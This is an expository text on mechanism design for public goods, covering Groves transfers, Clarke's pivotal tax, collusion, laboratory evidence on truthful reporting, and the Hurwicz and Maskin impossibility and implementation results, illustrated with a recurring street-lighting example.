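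The street example shows why that hope fails. Suppose the council adds a bonus to Carla's Groves transfer that depends on her own report. Reporting m when her true figure is a costs her (m − a)²/6, so she stays honest only if the lie raises her bonus by no more than that. Someone whose true figure is m faces the same loss from reporting a, so the bonuses for the two reports can differ by at most (m − a)²/6.

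For reports of 8 and 12, this limit is about 2.7. But the council must also keep people honest at every figure in between. If the gap is divided into a hundred steps of 0.04, the bonus can differ by at most 0.04²/6 across each step, or less than 0.03 across all hundred. Finer steps push the limit towards zero, so the bonus must be the same for every report, which makes it part of h_i.

This argument holds only if a can take any value between 8 and 12. If a could only be 8, 10 or 12, the council could charge someone who reports 12 0.5 more than the Groves transfer. A resident whose true figure is 12 would save 0.5 by reporting 10 but lose 0.67 on the lighting, so they would still report 12.

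Holmström proved the general result for any smoothly connected domain. In such a domain, one can turn any of a person's possible value functions into any other without leaving the domain, with values changing smoothly and at a limited rate. Every convex domain qualifies, because one can mix two value functions in changing proportions. For example, an equal mix of a = 8 and a = 12 is a = 10. The theorem therefore covers the street and the domain of all concave value functions, for which the economist Mark Walker had proved uniqueness separately.

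Holmström also gave a counterexample in which the domain is not smoothly connected. Two people choose a number between 0 and 1. The first person's value function has a kink at a point that only they know, and the efficient choice is always at the kink. Holmström adds to this person's Groves transfer an amount proportional to the point they report. Honesty remains a dominant strategy, although the payment is no longer a Groves transfer.

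With the kink, a liar loses more from a small lie. In the street example, the joint gain is flat near its maximum, so Carla loses less than 0.002 from a lie of 0.1, and almost any bonus would tempt her. At a kink, the joint gain falls steeply straight away. If it falls by half a unit for every unit of exaggeration, a bonus of a quarter of a unit per unit of exaggeration is too small to make lying worthwhile.

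Holmström regarded his theorem as bad news because Groves transfers generally don't balance the budget and narrowing the domain seldom allows any other kind of payment. Later work has extended the theorem more than weakened it. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (2025) covers cases in which one person's possible values depend on what the others report. *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains* (2020) applies Carbajal's 2010 necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness to decisions that unfold over time.

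The theorem also shortens impossibility proofs, because ruling out Groves transfers is enough. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (2024) shows that these transfers are unworkable in its model and concludes that no mechanism there can implement the efficient amount in dominant strategies, even with money from outside.

Giving up efficiency gives the designer only limited extra freedom. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) restates a theorem by Kevin Roberts for choices among three or more options when people may value each option at any amount of money. If every option can win and honesty is a dominant strategy, the rule must maximise a weighted sum of people's values plus a fixed bonus for each option. The designer can therefore depart from efficiency only by giving people different weights, such as counting Ana's value double, or by favouring particular options.

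More is possible on narrower domains of preferences. The council could split the cost equally, ask each neighbour how many hours they want, and choose the middle answer. The budget always balances, and nobody gains by lying, because a false answer can only move the middle further from what that person wants. Ana, Ben and Carla would ask for 4, 6 and 8 hours, and the street would get the efficient amount, 6. If Carla's a were 18, however, the efficient amount would be 8 hours, but the middle answer would still be 6 because the rule ignores how much more Carla wants.

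### When income matters

The proof treats Carla's payoff as her own value plus a sum of money. This works only if preferences are quasi-linear. If income affects what light is worth to her, she does not have a single value function to report.

Suppose Carla has 100 to spend, and her well-being equals the money she has left multiplied by 1 in the dark, 1.25 with one hour of light and 1.5 with two. She would pay at most 20 to go from no light to one hour, and at most 33.33 to go from no light to two. She reports these values honestly. Given the others' reports, her Groves payment would be 5 for one hour and 20 for two.

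| Hours | Payment | Honestly reported value | Value minus payment | Carla's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 118.75 |
| 2 | 20 | 33.33 | 13.33 | 120 |

The council maximises value minus payment and provides one hour, but Carla would be better off with two. She reports a value of 13.33 for the second hour, which is what it would be worth to her if she had paid the full 20 for the first. She has paid only 5, so she has more money left and would pay up to 15.83 for the second hour, which costs her 15. She therefore does better by overstating its value. How much she should overstate depends on her payments, which depend on the others' reports, so she has no dominant strategy.

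Baisa (2015) found the same pattern in Vickrey's auction for several identical items, when bidders want more of a good as they get richer. They bid honestly for the first item but tend to overstate the value of later ones, and the auction generally fails to give the items to those who value them most.

With a cheap good, the error may be small. In the example, honesty lowers Carla's well-being by about 1%. But even small departures from quasi-linear preferences matter for theory. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, identify the largest domain of preferences on which mechanisms with the main desirable properties of Vickrey–Clarke–Groves can exist, which is somewhat wider than the quasi-linear domain. If people may have any quasi-linear preferences and even one kind from outside this largest domain, the only such mechanism is dictatorship, in which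 one person's preferences determine the outcome.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces this kind of result to Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, who showed in the 1970s that, in quite general settings, dictatorship is the only mechanism with dominant strategies. The Academy says this and similar findings led economists to turn from dominant strategies to Bayesian equilibrium.

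## Clarke's pivotal tax

The Groves rule leaves the council free to choose h_i, the part of each payment that the person cannot influence. With h_i at zero, honesty on the street costs outsiders 108. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, had already proposed payments that avoid any such deficit. They amount to setting h_i at the highest net value the other people could have reached by choosing without person i. Person i then pays

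Under Clarke's pivotal tax, each person i pays a total of T_i, which is i's share of the cost of the public good plus any net value the others lose because the amount chosen differs from the amount best for them. This loss is the others' net value at the amount best for them minus their net value at the amount chosen.

The last two terms make up the pivotal tax, which is the loss that person i's report causes the others. The tax is never negative, because no amount is better for the others than the one that is best for them, so the payments always cover the cost. A person whose report changes the decision is pivotal and pays the tax, while everyone else pays only their share of the cost.

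On the street, each neighbour's share is 4 per hour. Without Ana, Ben and Carla would choose 7 hours, for a combined benefit of 49 after paying their shares. With Ana's report, the group chooses 6 hours, which reduces Ben and Carla's benefit to 48, so Ana owes a tax of 1. Without Carla, the other two would choose 5 hours and have 25 instead of 24, so she also owes 1. Ben owes nothing because the others would choose 6 hours without him.

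| | Others' choice, first version | Tax | Total payment | Gain | Others' choice, second version | Tax | Total payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 hours | 1 | 25 | 5 | 8 hours | 4 | 28 | −10 |
| Ben | 6 hours | 0 | 24 | 18 | 6 hours | 0 | 24 | 18 |
| Carla | 5 hours | 1 | 25 | 29 | 4 hours | 4 | 28 | 38 |
| Sum | | 2 | 74 | 52 | | 8 | 80 | 46 |

The council collects 74 in the first version and 80 in the second, for lighting that costs 72. In the second version, Ana pays 28 for something worth 18 to her. She is still better off reporting, because if she left the decision to Ben and Carla, they would choose 8 hours, and she would pay 32 for lighting worth 16 to her. But if she could stay out of the scheme, she would have no reason to join.

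### A price for each extra hour

Clarke described the payment as a fixed charge plus a variable one. A public body, perhaps a court, first assigns each person a price per unit, and these prices add up to the unit cost. The fixed charge is the assigned price times the amount the group would choose if that person simply accepted the price. Carla's fixed charge is 5 hours at 4 per hour, or 20.

The variable charge covers the move from that amount to the final one. Each extra hour costs Carla 12 minus its value to Ana and Ben, or 2y − 6. Going from 5 hours to 6 costs her 5, bringing her total to 25. Ana's fixed charge for 7 hours is 28, and she gets 3 back because her report reduces the lighting to 6 hours.

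Carla faced the same schedule, 2y − 6, under Lindahl's rule, but she paid the price of the last hour on every hour, so she asked for less light. Under Clarke's rule, she pays each price only for its own hour. She wants more light until the next hour costs what it is worth to her, so 2y − 6 = 12 − y and y = 6. Clarke presented the central idea of his proposal as having people treat the schedule as a marginal price rather than an average one.

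Vickrey's 1961 work dealt only with private goods. According to Tideman and Tullock (1976) in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, he proposed paying each trader in a market the net gain that the trader's reported supply or demand brought to everyone else, and noted that this would run a deficit. In his better-known auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is what the item was worth to the person who would otherwise have won it. In *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, Tideman and Plassmann (2016) trace a line from Vickrey's two schemes through Groves and Clarke to quadratic voting.

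### Choosing between options

The tax also works when a group chooses among several options. In an example from Tideman and Tullock, three voters state what each option is worth to them, compared with the one they like least.

| | A | B | C | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |

Majority voting produces a cycle here, since A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When the values are added up, A has the highest total, so it is chosen. Without voter 1, C would have won with 70 against 40 for A, so voter 1 pays the difference of 30. Without voter 3, B would have won with 80 against 50 for A, so voter 3 also pays 30.

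The taxes come to 60, although A is worth only 10 more to the group than B. Small groups can easily lose their entire gain to the tax. Suppose three people consider a project that costs 30, split equally, and that it is worth 22, 5 and 9 to them. Their net values are 12, −5 and −1, so the project goes ahead with a net gain of 6. The first person pays a tax of 6 because their valuation changes the decision and the other two together lose 6. If the council burns the money, the group is no better off than without the project.

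### The debate of 1976–77

Clarke's paper attracted little notice at first. Tideman and Tullock blamed his difficult writing style and an idea that strikes almost any welfare economist as wrong. Their own article recommended the tax for real public decisions. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no voting rule based only on people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Tideman and Tullock argued that the pivotal tax avoids this problem because people also say how much they care. They admitted that the tax would not solve every problem and that coalitions could exploit it, as they could every other voting method.

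Groves and Ledyard, in *Some Limitations of Demand Revealing Processes*, replied with five objections. The process usually wastes a budget surplus, it can bankrupt people, it may be unstable over time, and it can sometimes be manipulated by individuals and by coalitions. Tideman and Tullock answered that none of this made the process unacceptable. They added a sixth objection that they thought more serious, that it gives people too little reason to report accurately, though so does every other way of making collective decisions. Groves and Ledyard concluded that nobody had shown the process to be conclusively better than the alternatives, and that the question needed more theory and evidence.

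A person acting alone can manipulate the tax only if income affects what the good is worth to them, as it did for Carla when she had 100 to spend. Each person's best report then depends on the others' reports, so if the council asked repeatedly, people might keep revising their answers. Tideman and Tullock acknowledged this circularity but would have told people to report their best guess. They expected the taxes to be too small for the circularity to matter.

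The danger of bankruptcy is harder to dismiss. If a town votes on turning somebody's house into a park, and the neighbours value the park more than the owner values the house, the owner loses it without compensation. Tideman and Tullock pointed out that majority rule has the same defect, and proposed constitutional limits on what people may vote on as a remedy for both. For example, a town could consider taking someone's property only if the proposal included reasonable compensation.

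A more ambitious answer is to set better cost shares. If the council had assigned the Lindahl shares of 2, 4 and 6 per hour, any two neighbours would still have chosen 6 hours if the third were left out, and nobody would have owed tax. In the second version, shares of 0, 4 and 8 would also have spared Ana her loss. The council doesn't know these figures, so Tideman and Tullock suggested hiring an official to estimate them and cutting the official's pay as the total tax rises. The official could use statistics on incomes and tastes but not a person's own past reports, because people would understate their values if that could lower their share next time.

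### What to do with the surplus

In large groups the surplus is tiny when the amount of the good can vary continuously. Suppose the street has 300 residents, a hundred each like Ana, Ben and Carla, and an hour of lighting costs 1,200. The efficient amount is still 6 hours, and each person's share of the hourly cost is still 4. The lighting costs 7,200 in total, while the pivotal taxes add up to about 1.34, less than when there were only three neighbours. The taxes are so small because one resident among 300 can hardly change the number of hours, and so can hardly harm the others.

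Clarke derived a formula for the surplus when a 1% higher price reduces demand by 1%. If each of n people has a marginal value that differs from their assigned price by a proportion D, the surplus is D²/(2(n − 1)) of the total cost. With eleven people and a difference of 10%, that is 0.05% of the cost. Tideman and Tullock estimated that if Americans voted on the whole federal budget, the taxes would total about $2,000, or a thousandth of a cent per person. This assumes that the typical gap between a person's marginal value and tax share is no larger than the average share. The tax grows with the square of the gap, so gaps ten times as large would bring the total to $200,000, which is still trivial for a federal budget.

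With a yes-or-no project, one person is rarely pivotal in a large group, but many people are pivotal at once when the vote is close. Green and Laffont reported that the expected total of these taxes grows no faster than the square root of the number of people asked, so the expected tax per person still shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

Tideman and Tullock recommended wasting the surplus, arguing that every method of reaching a decision costs something. They also suggested giving it to people who had no vote, or having two communities swap their surpluses. Clarke mentioned paying out the expected surplus before anyone reports. Under all these proposals, people's reports don't affect how much of this money they receive.

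Equal refunds fail that test. If each of the three neighbours got back a third of the taxes, Carla could increase her refund by exaggerating, because a more extreme report raises the total. If Ana and Ben reported honestly, she would do best to report 13.5 instead of 12, although she would gain only 0.25. Tideman and Tullock thought the distortion would be minimal with more than about a hundred voters.

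Later economists and computer scientists found refunds that preserve the incentive to report honestly even in small groups. Martin Bailey proposed in 1997 that each person receive an equal fraction of the surplus that would have arisen without them. Under Ruggiero Cavallo's more cautious rule of 2006, the council holds the others' reports fixed, finds the smallest total tax that any report by that person could have produced, and refunds 1/n of it to them. Given Ana's and Ben's reports, the total tax would have been at least 0.5 whatever Carla reported, so she receives a third of 0.5. Ana receives the same amount, and Ben receives a third of 2. The council returns 1 of the 2 it collected, and the rule ensures that it never runs a deficit.

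On this street it could also return the rest, because Groves transfers can balance the budget here. The total tax is the sum of the squared differences between each pair of reports, divided by 12, or (4 + 4 + 16)/12 = 2. If the part of the tax from each pair goes to the third neighbour, Ana and Carla each get back 0.33 and Ben gets back 1.33.

With the yes-or-no project, by contrast, Cavallo's rule refunds nothing if people may report any number. Whatever the others report, a person could back the side the others favour overall with a number so large that nobody is pivotal, which makes the smallest possible tax zero.

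Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer, and independently Hervé Moulin, looked for the best refunds that a designer can guarantee when allocating identical items. With ten bidders for a single item, the Guo–Conitzer rule always returns at least 98% of the payments. Public projects proved more difficult, but in 2019 Guo proposed a refund rule for them that guarantees the group a share of the best possible total payoff, and this share approaches 100% as the group grows. The surplus is therefore a serious cost mainly in small groups, and even there a council can often recover part of it.

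### Collusion

In the example of the project that costs 30, two of the three people can also block the project by colluding. The second and third have net values of −5 and −1. If each reports −20, the reports add up to −28 and the project fails. Neither pays any tax, because the project would still have failed if either one's report had been left out. They avoid losses of 5 and 1, while the first person forgoes a gain of 12.

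Neither could have done this alone. If only the second person reports −20, that person is pivotal and pays 11 to avoid a loss of 5. Acting together is still risky, because if the first person's net value had been 25 instead of 12, each conspirator would have been pivotal and owed 5. They also have to trust each other, because once the third person reports −20, the second can go back to the honest −5 without owing anything. The project still fails, but the third person is now pivotal and owes 7.

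No choice of h_i can rule out such conspiracies. Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, proved that coalitions can manipulate any rule for yes-or-no projects that always makes the efficient decision and makes honesty a dominant strategy for each individual. This holds even if the designer needs to deter coalitions of only one particular size, such as groups of five. A council that knew who had joined which coalition could treat each coalition as one person, but it usually doesn't know.

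Green and Laffont then calculated how much coalitions could gain by misreporting under the pivotal tax. In a large population, each member does best to report roughly the whole coalition's value. Ten people who each stand to gain 1 from a project would each report about 10. But a small coalition seldom changes the decision. If the total of nonmembers' reports follows a bell curve centred on zero, the gain per member grows with the cube of the coalition's size and shrinks with the square root of the population. The chance that any coalition smaller than about the sixth root of the population can gain a noticeable amount per member therefore falls to zero as the population grows.

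This is less reassuring than it sounds, since the sixth root of a million is only 10. For larger coalitions, Green and Laffont argued on practical grounds that members would be tempted to break the agreement, that their exaggerated reports would stand out, and that the authorities could infiltrate the group. These arguments are less persuasive for political parties, unions and trade associations, which are already organised and could advise their members openly.

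Tideman and Tullock found that the benefit of collusion also grows with the square of the error in the members' cost shares. More accurate shares would therefore reduce collusion as well as taxes. In the laboratory, people do not seem to collude spontaneously. *The pivotal mechanism revisited* (2025) reports an experiment in which two subgroups had opposing interests and everyone knew everyone else's preferences. The members of one subgroup could collude simply by all doing the same thing, yet there was little sign of collusion without an explicit agreement.

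### Little reason to report carefully

The reward for honesty shrinks in a large group for the same reason the surplus does. On the street with three neighbours, a person whose report is off by 4 loses 2.67. With 300 residents, the loss is less than 0.03. Honesty is still the best strategy, but hardly anyone would notice the difference, and working out what an hour of light is worth takes effort.

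Green and Laffont, in *Imperfect Personal Information and the Demand Revealing Process*, modelled people who don't know their own net value for a yes-or-no project but can find it out at a cost. Those who don't find out report zero, their best guess. Suppose net values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 100. If a hundred other people have found out and reported their true values, doing the same is worth about 2 on average. With ten thousand others it is worth 0.20, and with a million, 0.02. Anyone whose cost of finding out exceeds this benefit will report zero.

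As the council asks more people, the proportion who investigate therefore falls, although their number rises. Green and Laffont again proposed asking only a random sample, this time to give each answer more weight and to balance the accuracy of the decision against the effort people spend investigating. In their model, a sample of the best size gives a better result than asking everybody, but a worse one than if people knew their values without effort.

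They acknowledged that under their proposal the council would hear only from the people who find it easiest to judge a project, and that these people may value it differently from everyone else. Paying everyone for their effort would not solve this, because the council can't make people think about the information it gives them.

Clarke proposed instead that most people would say nothing and accept their assigned charge, much as many citizens don't vote. The government could estimate their demand from income and other observable facts, while people with unusual tastes would join groups that reported on their behalf. This arrangement saves effort, but the groups could also coordinate false reports.

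### Honesty in the laboratory

Most subjects do not report honestly, even when experimenters make the stakes large enough to matter and tell them exactly what a project is worth to them. In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) ran simple, direct tests of the rule and found that only about 10% of reports were honest. The groups lost much more from false reports than the researchers expected, even compared with earlier research on related rules. The researchers could not explain why, and concluded that the rule did not merit further consideration for practical use.

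Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suspected that subjects could not see why honesty was best. In a yes-or-no decision, honesty is only weakly dominant, which means it never does worse than another report, but in any given situation many other reports do just as well. For example, when the other two report a total of 11, the person whose net value is −5 can report −5, 0, 50 or any other number no lower than −11, and the project goes ahead with the same payment.

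A false report does harm only when it changes the decision. If this person reports 10 instead of −5, the decision changes only when the others' total is between −10 and 5. Otherwise the payoff is the same as for an honest report, so a subject can exaggerate for many rounds without seeing a reason to stop. The subject has to compare payoffs across situations that may never come up to recognise that honesty is best.

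Mori and Kawagoe therefore varied how much subjects could learn about their payoffs. Subjects who received no extra help did poorly. Those who experienced a variety of true values for the project gave reports closer to the truth. A third group received detailed payoff tables and did significantly better, but still only 47% of its reports were honest.

Weak dominance also allows bad equilibria. When the second and third person both report −20, neither can do better by changing their report alone, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium even though it blocks an efficient project. People could get stuck there without conspiring. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2003), in *Secure Implementation*, looked for rules without this defect, in which honesty is a dominant strategy and no Nash equilibrium gives a bad outcome. One example is a Groves rule for people with single-peaked preferences, who each have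 a favourite amount and like other amounts less the further they are from it. The lighting example avoids the defect because every false report changes the hours a little and leaves the liar worse off.

In *Secure Implementation Experiments*, Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006) had pairs of subjects choose from payoff tables, so the subjects did not have to work out the rules. One table came from the pivotal tax for a yes-or-no project, which has many Nash equilibria. The other came from a Groves rule with single-peaked preferences, where honesty is strictly best and the equilibrium is unique. Both partners chose the honest strategy in about half of the pairs under the pivotal tax and in 81% under the other rule. If partners chose independently, about 70% of individuals were honest under the pivotal tax and about 90% under the other rule.

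The comparison suggests that much of the dishonesty in the earlier experiments came from incentives subjects could not see. But each subject here had only one partner, so a false report had a large effect on their own payoff. In a group of hundreds, reporting honestly about the street would still be strictly best, but only by fractions of a cent.

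## Hurwicz's outcome functions and his impossibility theorem

Groves and Clarke each began with a rule and showed that people would be honest under it. Hurwicz instead asked what any rule could achieve. His answer explains why none of the rules so far could have every desirable property.

### The institution as the unknown

The question grew out of a debate in the 1930s about whether a socialist economy could allocate goods as well as markets do. Myerson (2007) explains in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* that price theory could not settle the debate, because showing that free markets are efficient under certain conditions did not prove that a command economy couldn't do equally well. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that economists should compare institutions by how well they communicate what scattered individuals know about their own wants and resources. He accused economists,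 especially mathematical ones, of neglecting this. According to Myerson, Hurwicz led the mathematical economists who took up the challenge.

*The design of resource allocation mechanisms* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1977) treats the economic system as the unknown in a problem rather than as given. The problem is typically to find a better system than the existing one. Hurwicz expressed this unknown mathematically by defining a mechanism by its messages and outcome function. For example, Lindahl's rule and Clarke's can use the same messages, the reported a's, and differ only in their payments.

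In 1960 Hurwicz compared mechanisms by their efficiency and by how much information they require. *Optimality and informational efficiency in resource allocation processes* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1977), a reprint of that work, describes a "greed process" that is efficient in more economies than perfect competition is, including some with indivisible goods or increasing returns. The process requires more information than a market does and works only if there are no external effects, so it doesn't help with a street lamp that one neighbour buys and all three enjoy.

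This early work largely assumed that people would follow the rules, but in 1972 Hurwicz asked whether they would want to. A council can penalise a resident who openly breaks the rules, but not one who behaves exactly as an honest person with different tastes would. Hurwicz called a mechanism incentive compatible if nobody can gain by this kind of pretence. When people report their preferences directly, this means honesty is a dominant strategy. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, credit him with the term and find a hint of the idea in his 1960 paper.

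### The theorem of 1972

Hurwicz's theorem starts with private goods, where the free-rider problem does not arise. Suppose a baker has 12 loaves and a winemaker has 12 bottles. Each always spends half their wealth on bread and half on wine. If both are honest, the market price is one bottle per loaf, and each ends up with 6 loaves and 6 bottles.

Suppose the baker acts like someone who spends two-thirds of their wealth on bread. The baker keeps 8 loaves and offers only 4 for sale. The winemaker still spends 6 bottles on bread, so the price rises to 1.5 bottles per loaf, and the baker ends up with 8 loaves and 6 bottles. Nobody can prove that the baker lied. The outcome is inefficient because the baker would now sell another loaf for 0.75 of a bottle and the winemaker would pay 1.5, but the false preferences rule out that trade.

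Hurwicz proved that replacing the market with another mechanism would not solve the problem. In a standard exchange economy with a finite number of people, no mechanism can always make honesty a dominant strategy, reach an efficient outcome and satisfy voluntary participation, which here means that everyone does at least as well as without trading.

A mechanism can combine any two of the three properties of efficiency, voluntary participation and truthfulness. Giving everything to one person chosen in advance is efficient and leaves nobody a reason to lie. A ban on trade also keeps people honest, and it makes nobody worse off than before. A market in which everyone takes prices as given is efficient and voluntary, but people may gain by misrepresenting what they want.

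An example with figures from Myerson's lecture shows how the three requirements conflict. A single object is worth either 0 or 80 to its owner, and either 20 or 100 to a buyer. Efficiency requires a sale unless the owner values the object at 80 and the buyer values it at 20.

When the buyer's value is 100, the object is sold whatever the owner reports. The price therefore can't depend on the owner's report, or the owner would choose whichever report brought more money. It must be at least 80, because an owner who values the object at 80 would refuse a lower price. When the owner's value is 0, the same reasoning applies to the buyer, and the price can be at most 20. If the owner's value is 0 and the buyer's is 100, the price has to be both at least 80 and at most 20, which is impossible.

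With private goods, the problem fades as the number of traders grows. If there were a hundred bakers and a hundred winemakers, a baker who told the same lie would hardly move the price, and would end up with 8 loaves but only about 4 bottles, which is worse than 6 of each. This argument does not carry over to public goods, and Ledyard and Roberts (1975) extended the impossibility result to them in *On the Incentive Problem with Public Goods*.

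### When a Groves rule can balance the budget

An efficient outcome wastes no money, so the budget must balance. Only Groves transfers combine the efficient amount of the public good with honesty as a dominant strategy, so the remaining question is when they balance the budget.

Let W be the largest total net value the group can reach, given everyone's reports. When the Groves payments of all n people are added up, each person's reported net value appears n − 1 times, so the total is

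c·y − (n − 1)·W + h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n.

This equals the cost c·y only if

h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n = (n − 1)·W.

Each h_i leaves out person i's own report. If the reports are numbers and both sides are differentiated once with respect to every person's report, each h_i disappears, because it does not change with one of those reports. Balance therefore requires that

∂ⁿW/∂m_1∂m_2…∂m_n = 0.

Conversely, if this derivative is always zero, W contains no term that depends on all n reports together, so it can be split into parts that each leave out someone's report. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, proved an equivalent test, which lets a designer check whether balance is possible without first constructing the payments.

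In the street example, every neighbour's marginal value falls by 1 per hour, and the council knows this. If S is the sum of the reported a's, then

W = (S − 12)²/(2n).

With two neighbours, differentiating W once with respect to each report gives 1/2, so the test fails. For example, suppose only Ana and Ben share the lamp, and each can report 8 or 10. W is 4 if both report 8, 9 if one reports 8 and the other 10, and 16 if both report 10. The two h terms must add up to W in every case. No h values can satisfy this, because the four possible values would have to total 4 + 16 = 20 from the two cases where the reports match, but 9 + 9 = 18 from the two cases where they differ.

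With three neighbours, W is still a square, so each of its terms involves at most two reports, and the third derivative is zero. Laffont and Maskin credit Groves and Loeb with first showing that balance is possible for this kind of value function with three or more people.

To construct the payments, write r_i = m_i − 4 for each person's reported figure minus their share of the hourly cost. The h terms must add up to 2W = (r_1 + r_2 + r_3)²/3. The council can divide each squared term equally between the two other people and assign each product to the person it leaves out. For Ana, whose neighbours are persons 2 and 3, this gives

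h_1 = (r_2² + r_3²)/6 + 2·r_2·r_3/3.

| | h_i, first version | Payment | Gain | h_i, second version | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 48⅔ | 24⅔ | 5⅓ | 62⅔ | 26⅔ | −8⅔ |
| Ben | 34⅔ | 22⅔ | 19⅓ | 30⅔ | 18⅔ | 23⅓ |
| Carla | 24⅔ | 24⅔ | 29⅓ | 14⅔ | 26⅔ | 39⅓ |
| Sum | 108 | 72 | 54 | 108 | 72 | 54 |

These are also the payments under the pivotal tax if the council returns the whole surplus as described earlier. Honesty is a dominant strategy, the street gets 6 hours, and no money is wasted. In the second version, however, Ana pays 26⅔ for lighting worth 18 to her.

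### Why Ana would stay out

A different choice of h_i could spare Ana this loss, but it could not satisfy everybody. Suppose each neighbour's a could be anything from 6 to 14. Under any Groves transfer, an honest person gains W − h_i, so voluntary participation requires h_i to be no greater than W. Since h_i can't change with person i's report, it must be no greater than W even when person i's a is 6.

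In the second version, Ana's a is already 6, so her h_i can be at most 54. The limit is 32⅔ for Ben and 16⅔ for Carla, the values W would take if Ben's a or Carla's a, respectively, were 6. The three limits total 103⅓, but the council needs 108 to cover the bill, so it would be at least 4⅔ short even if it were willing to collect too much in other cases. A version of the result for public goods therefore holds for the street.

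Voluntary participation is possible if the council gives up on providing the efficient amount. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments*, examine rules in which honesty is a dominant strategy, everyone participates willingly and no money comes from outside. Under their assumptions, which include regularity conditions on the rule, the only such rule gives the group the smallest amount that any member wants.

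If the neighbours split the cost equally, they would follow Ana. The street would get 4 hours in the first version and 2 in the second, for joint gains of 48 and 30 instead of 54. The efficiency loss depends on how much the neighbours differ.

### How general the failure is

Balance on the street depends on the council knowing how fast marginal values fall. Suppose it knows the three a's, 8, 10 and 12, but each person's marginal value could fall by anything from 1 to 2 per hour. The neighbours now report these slopes instead. The best amount is 18 divided by the sum of the slopes, and

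W = 162/(sum of the slopes).

Each person's slope now changes the effect of both other slopes, and no h_i can account for an interaction among all three reports. If every slope is either 1 or 2, there are eight cases. Balance requires the h terms to total 302.4 across the four cases in which nobody or exactly two people report a slope of 2, and 297 across the four in which one person or all three do. But changing person i's report moves a case from one group to the other without changing h_i, so both totals are sums of the same twelve h values and must be equal. Balance therefore fails in at least one of the eight cases.

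Laffont and Maskin found that balance also fails for several other families of value functions, including ones with logarithmic and exponential terms. They conjectured that the quadratic case, with known slopes, is the only interesting one in which balance is possible.

Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, showed that in a broad class of problems that includes allocating public goods, any mechanism in which nobody can gain by lying produces inefficient outcomes "virtually everywhere". Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, extended this to exchange economies. They considered mechanisms whose outcomes change continuously with people's reports, in economies that cannot be split into groups with no conflicting interests. If such a mechanism gives an efficient outcome, an arbitrarily small change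 in people's preferences can make the outcome inefficient, and it will stay inefficient under any further change that is small enough.

This result does not apply to the street because the council allows only a narrow range of preferences. Walker's result also concerns how often outcomes are inefficient, not how much people lose. In a large group the loss can be trivial, as it was for the pivotal tax with 300 residents, although Ana still has her reason to stay out.

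### Asking only for Nash equilibrium

Hurwicz's framework allows a designer to require only a Nash equilibrium rather than dominant strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, each person's message is a best reply to the others' messages. Groves and Ledyard published the first efficient rule for public goods based on this idea in 1977, and Hurwicz followed in 1979 with rules that reach the Lindahl shares.

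The change does not help if the council still asks people only for their own a's and wants honest answers. As with Groves and Loeb's firms, if honesty is a best reply to honest reports whatever the others' true values are, it is a best reply to any reports, so it is again a dominant strategy. The council can avoid this by letting people send other kinds of messages, such as proposed changes to the amount of the good. Dasgupta and colleagues note that these messages may have no obvious economic meaning.

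A designer who relies on such messages faces the problem of implementation. Dasgupta and colleagues state two requirements for it. For every combination of preferences people might have, the mechanism must have at least one equilibrium, and every equilibrium must give an outcome the designer would accept. Full implementation also requires each acceptable outcome to result from some equilibrium.

Maskin found that a mechanism can implement a goal in Nash equilibrium only if the goal satisfies a condition called Maskin monotonicity. Suppose the designer accepts an outcome x, and then people's preferences change. If x has not fallen relative to any other outcome in anybody's ranking, the designer must still accept x.

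The proof starts with an equilibrium outcome x. Because x is an equilibrium outcome, nobody can reach anything they prefer to x by changing their message. After the change in preferences, everything they could reach is still no better for them than x. The old messages therefore still form an equilibrium with the outcome x, even if the designer no longer wants x.

Many familiar goals fail this condition. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of seven voters who choose the option with the most first-place rankings. Three rank a first, two rank b first, and two rank c first, b second and a last, so a wins. If the last two move c to the bottom of their rankings, they now rank b first and a second. Option a has not fallen in anyone's ranking, but b wins by four votes to three. Therefore, no mechanism can implement this voting rule in Nash equilibrium.

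In the street example, the condition separates two goals that led to the same payments in the first version. The Lindahl payments of 12, 24 and 36 give everyone a gain of 18. A council might want these payments because they match people's marginal values, or because they divide the joint gain equally. Now suppose the first hour of light becomes worth 9 more to Carla, and nothing else changes. In her ranking, six hours of light at a payment of 36 has not fallen relative to any other outcome.

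The Lindahl payments stay the same, because nobody's marginal value at 6 hours has changed. But the joint gain is now 63, so equal gains of 21 would require payments of 9, 21 and 42. The goal of equal gains therefore violates monotonicity, and the council can't achieve it with any design of messages. Laffont and Maskin's 1982 paper gives the general reason. When preferences are quasi-linear and the goal specifies one outcome, payments in a Nash equilibrium can depend only on the amount of the good and on people's marginal values at that amount.

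They also found that, in their model, a mechanism can implement the same rules for choosing the amount of the good in Nash equilibrium as in dominant strategies. In Nash equilibrium, however, the payments can always balance the budget, which is usually impossible in dominant strategies when a council wants the efficient amount.

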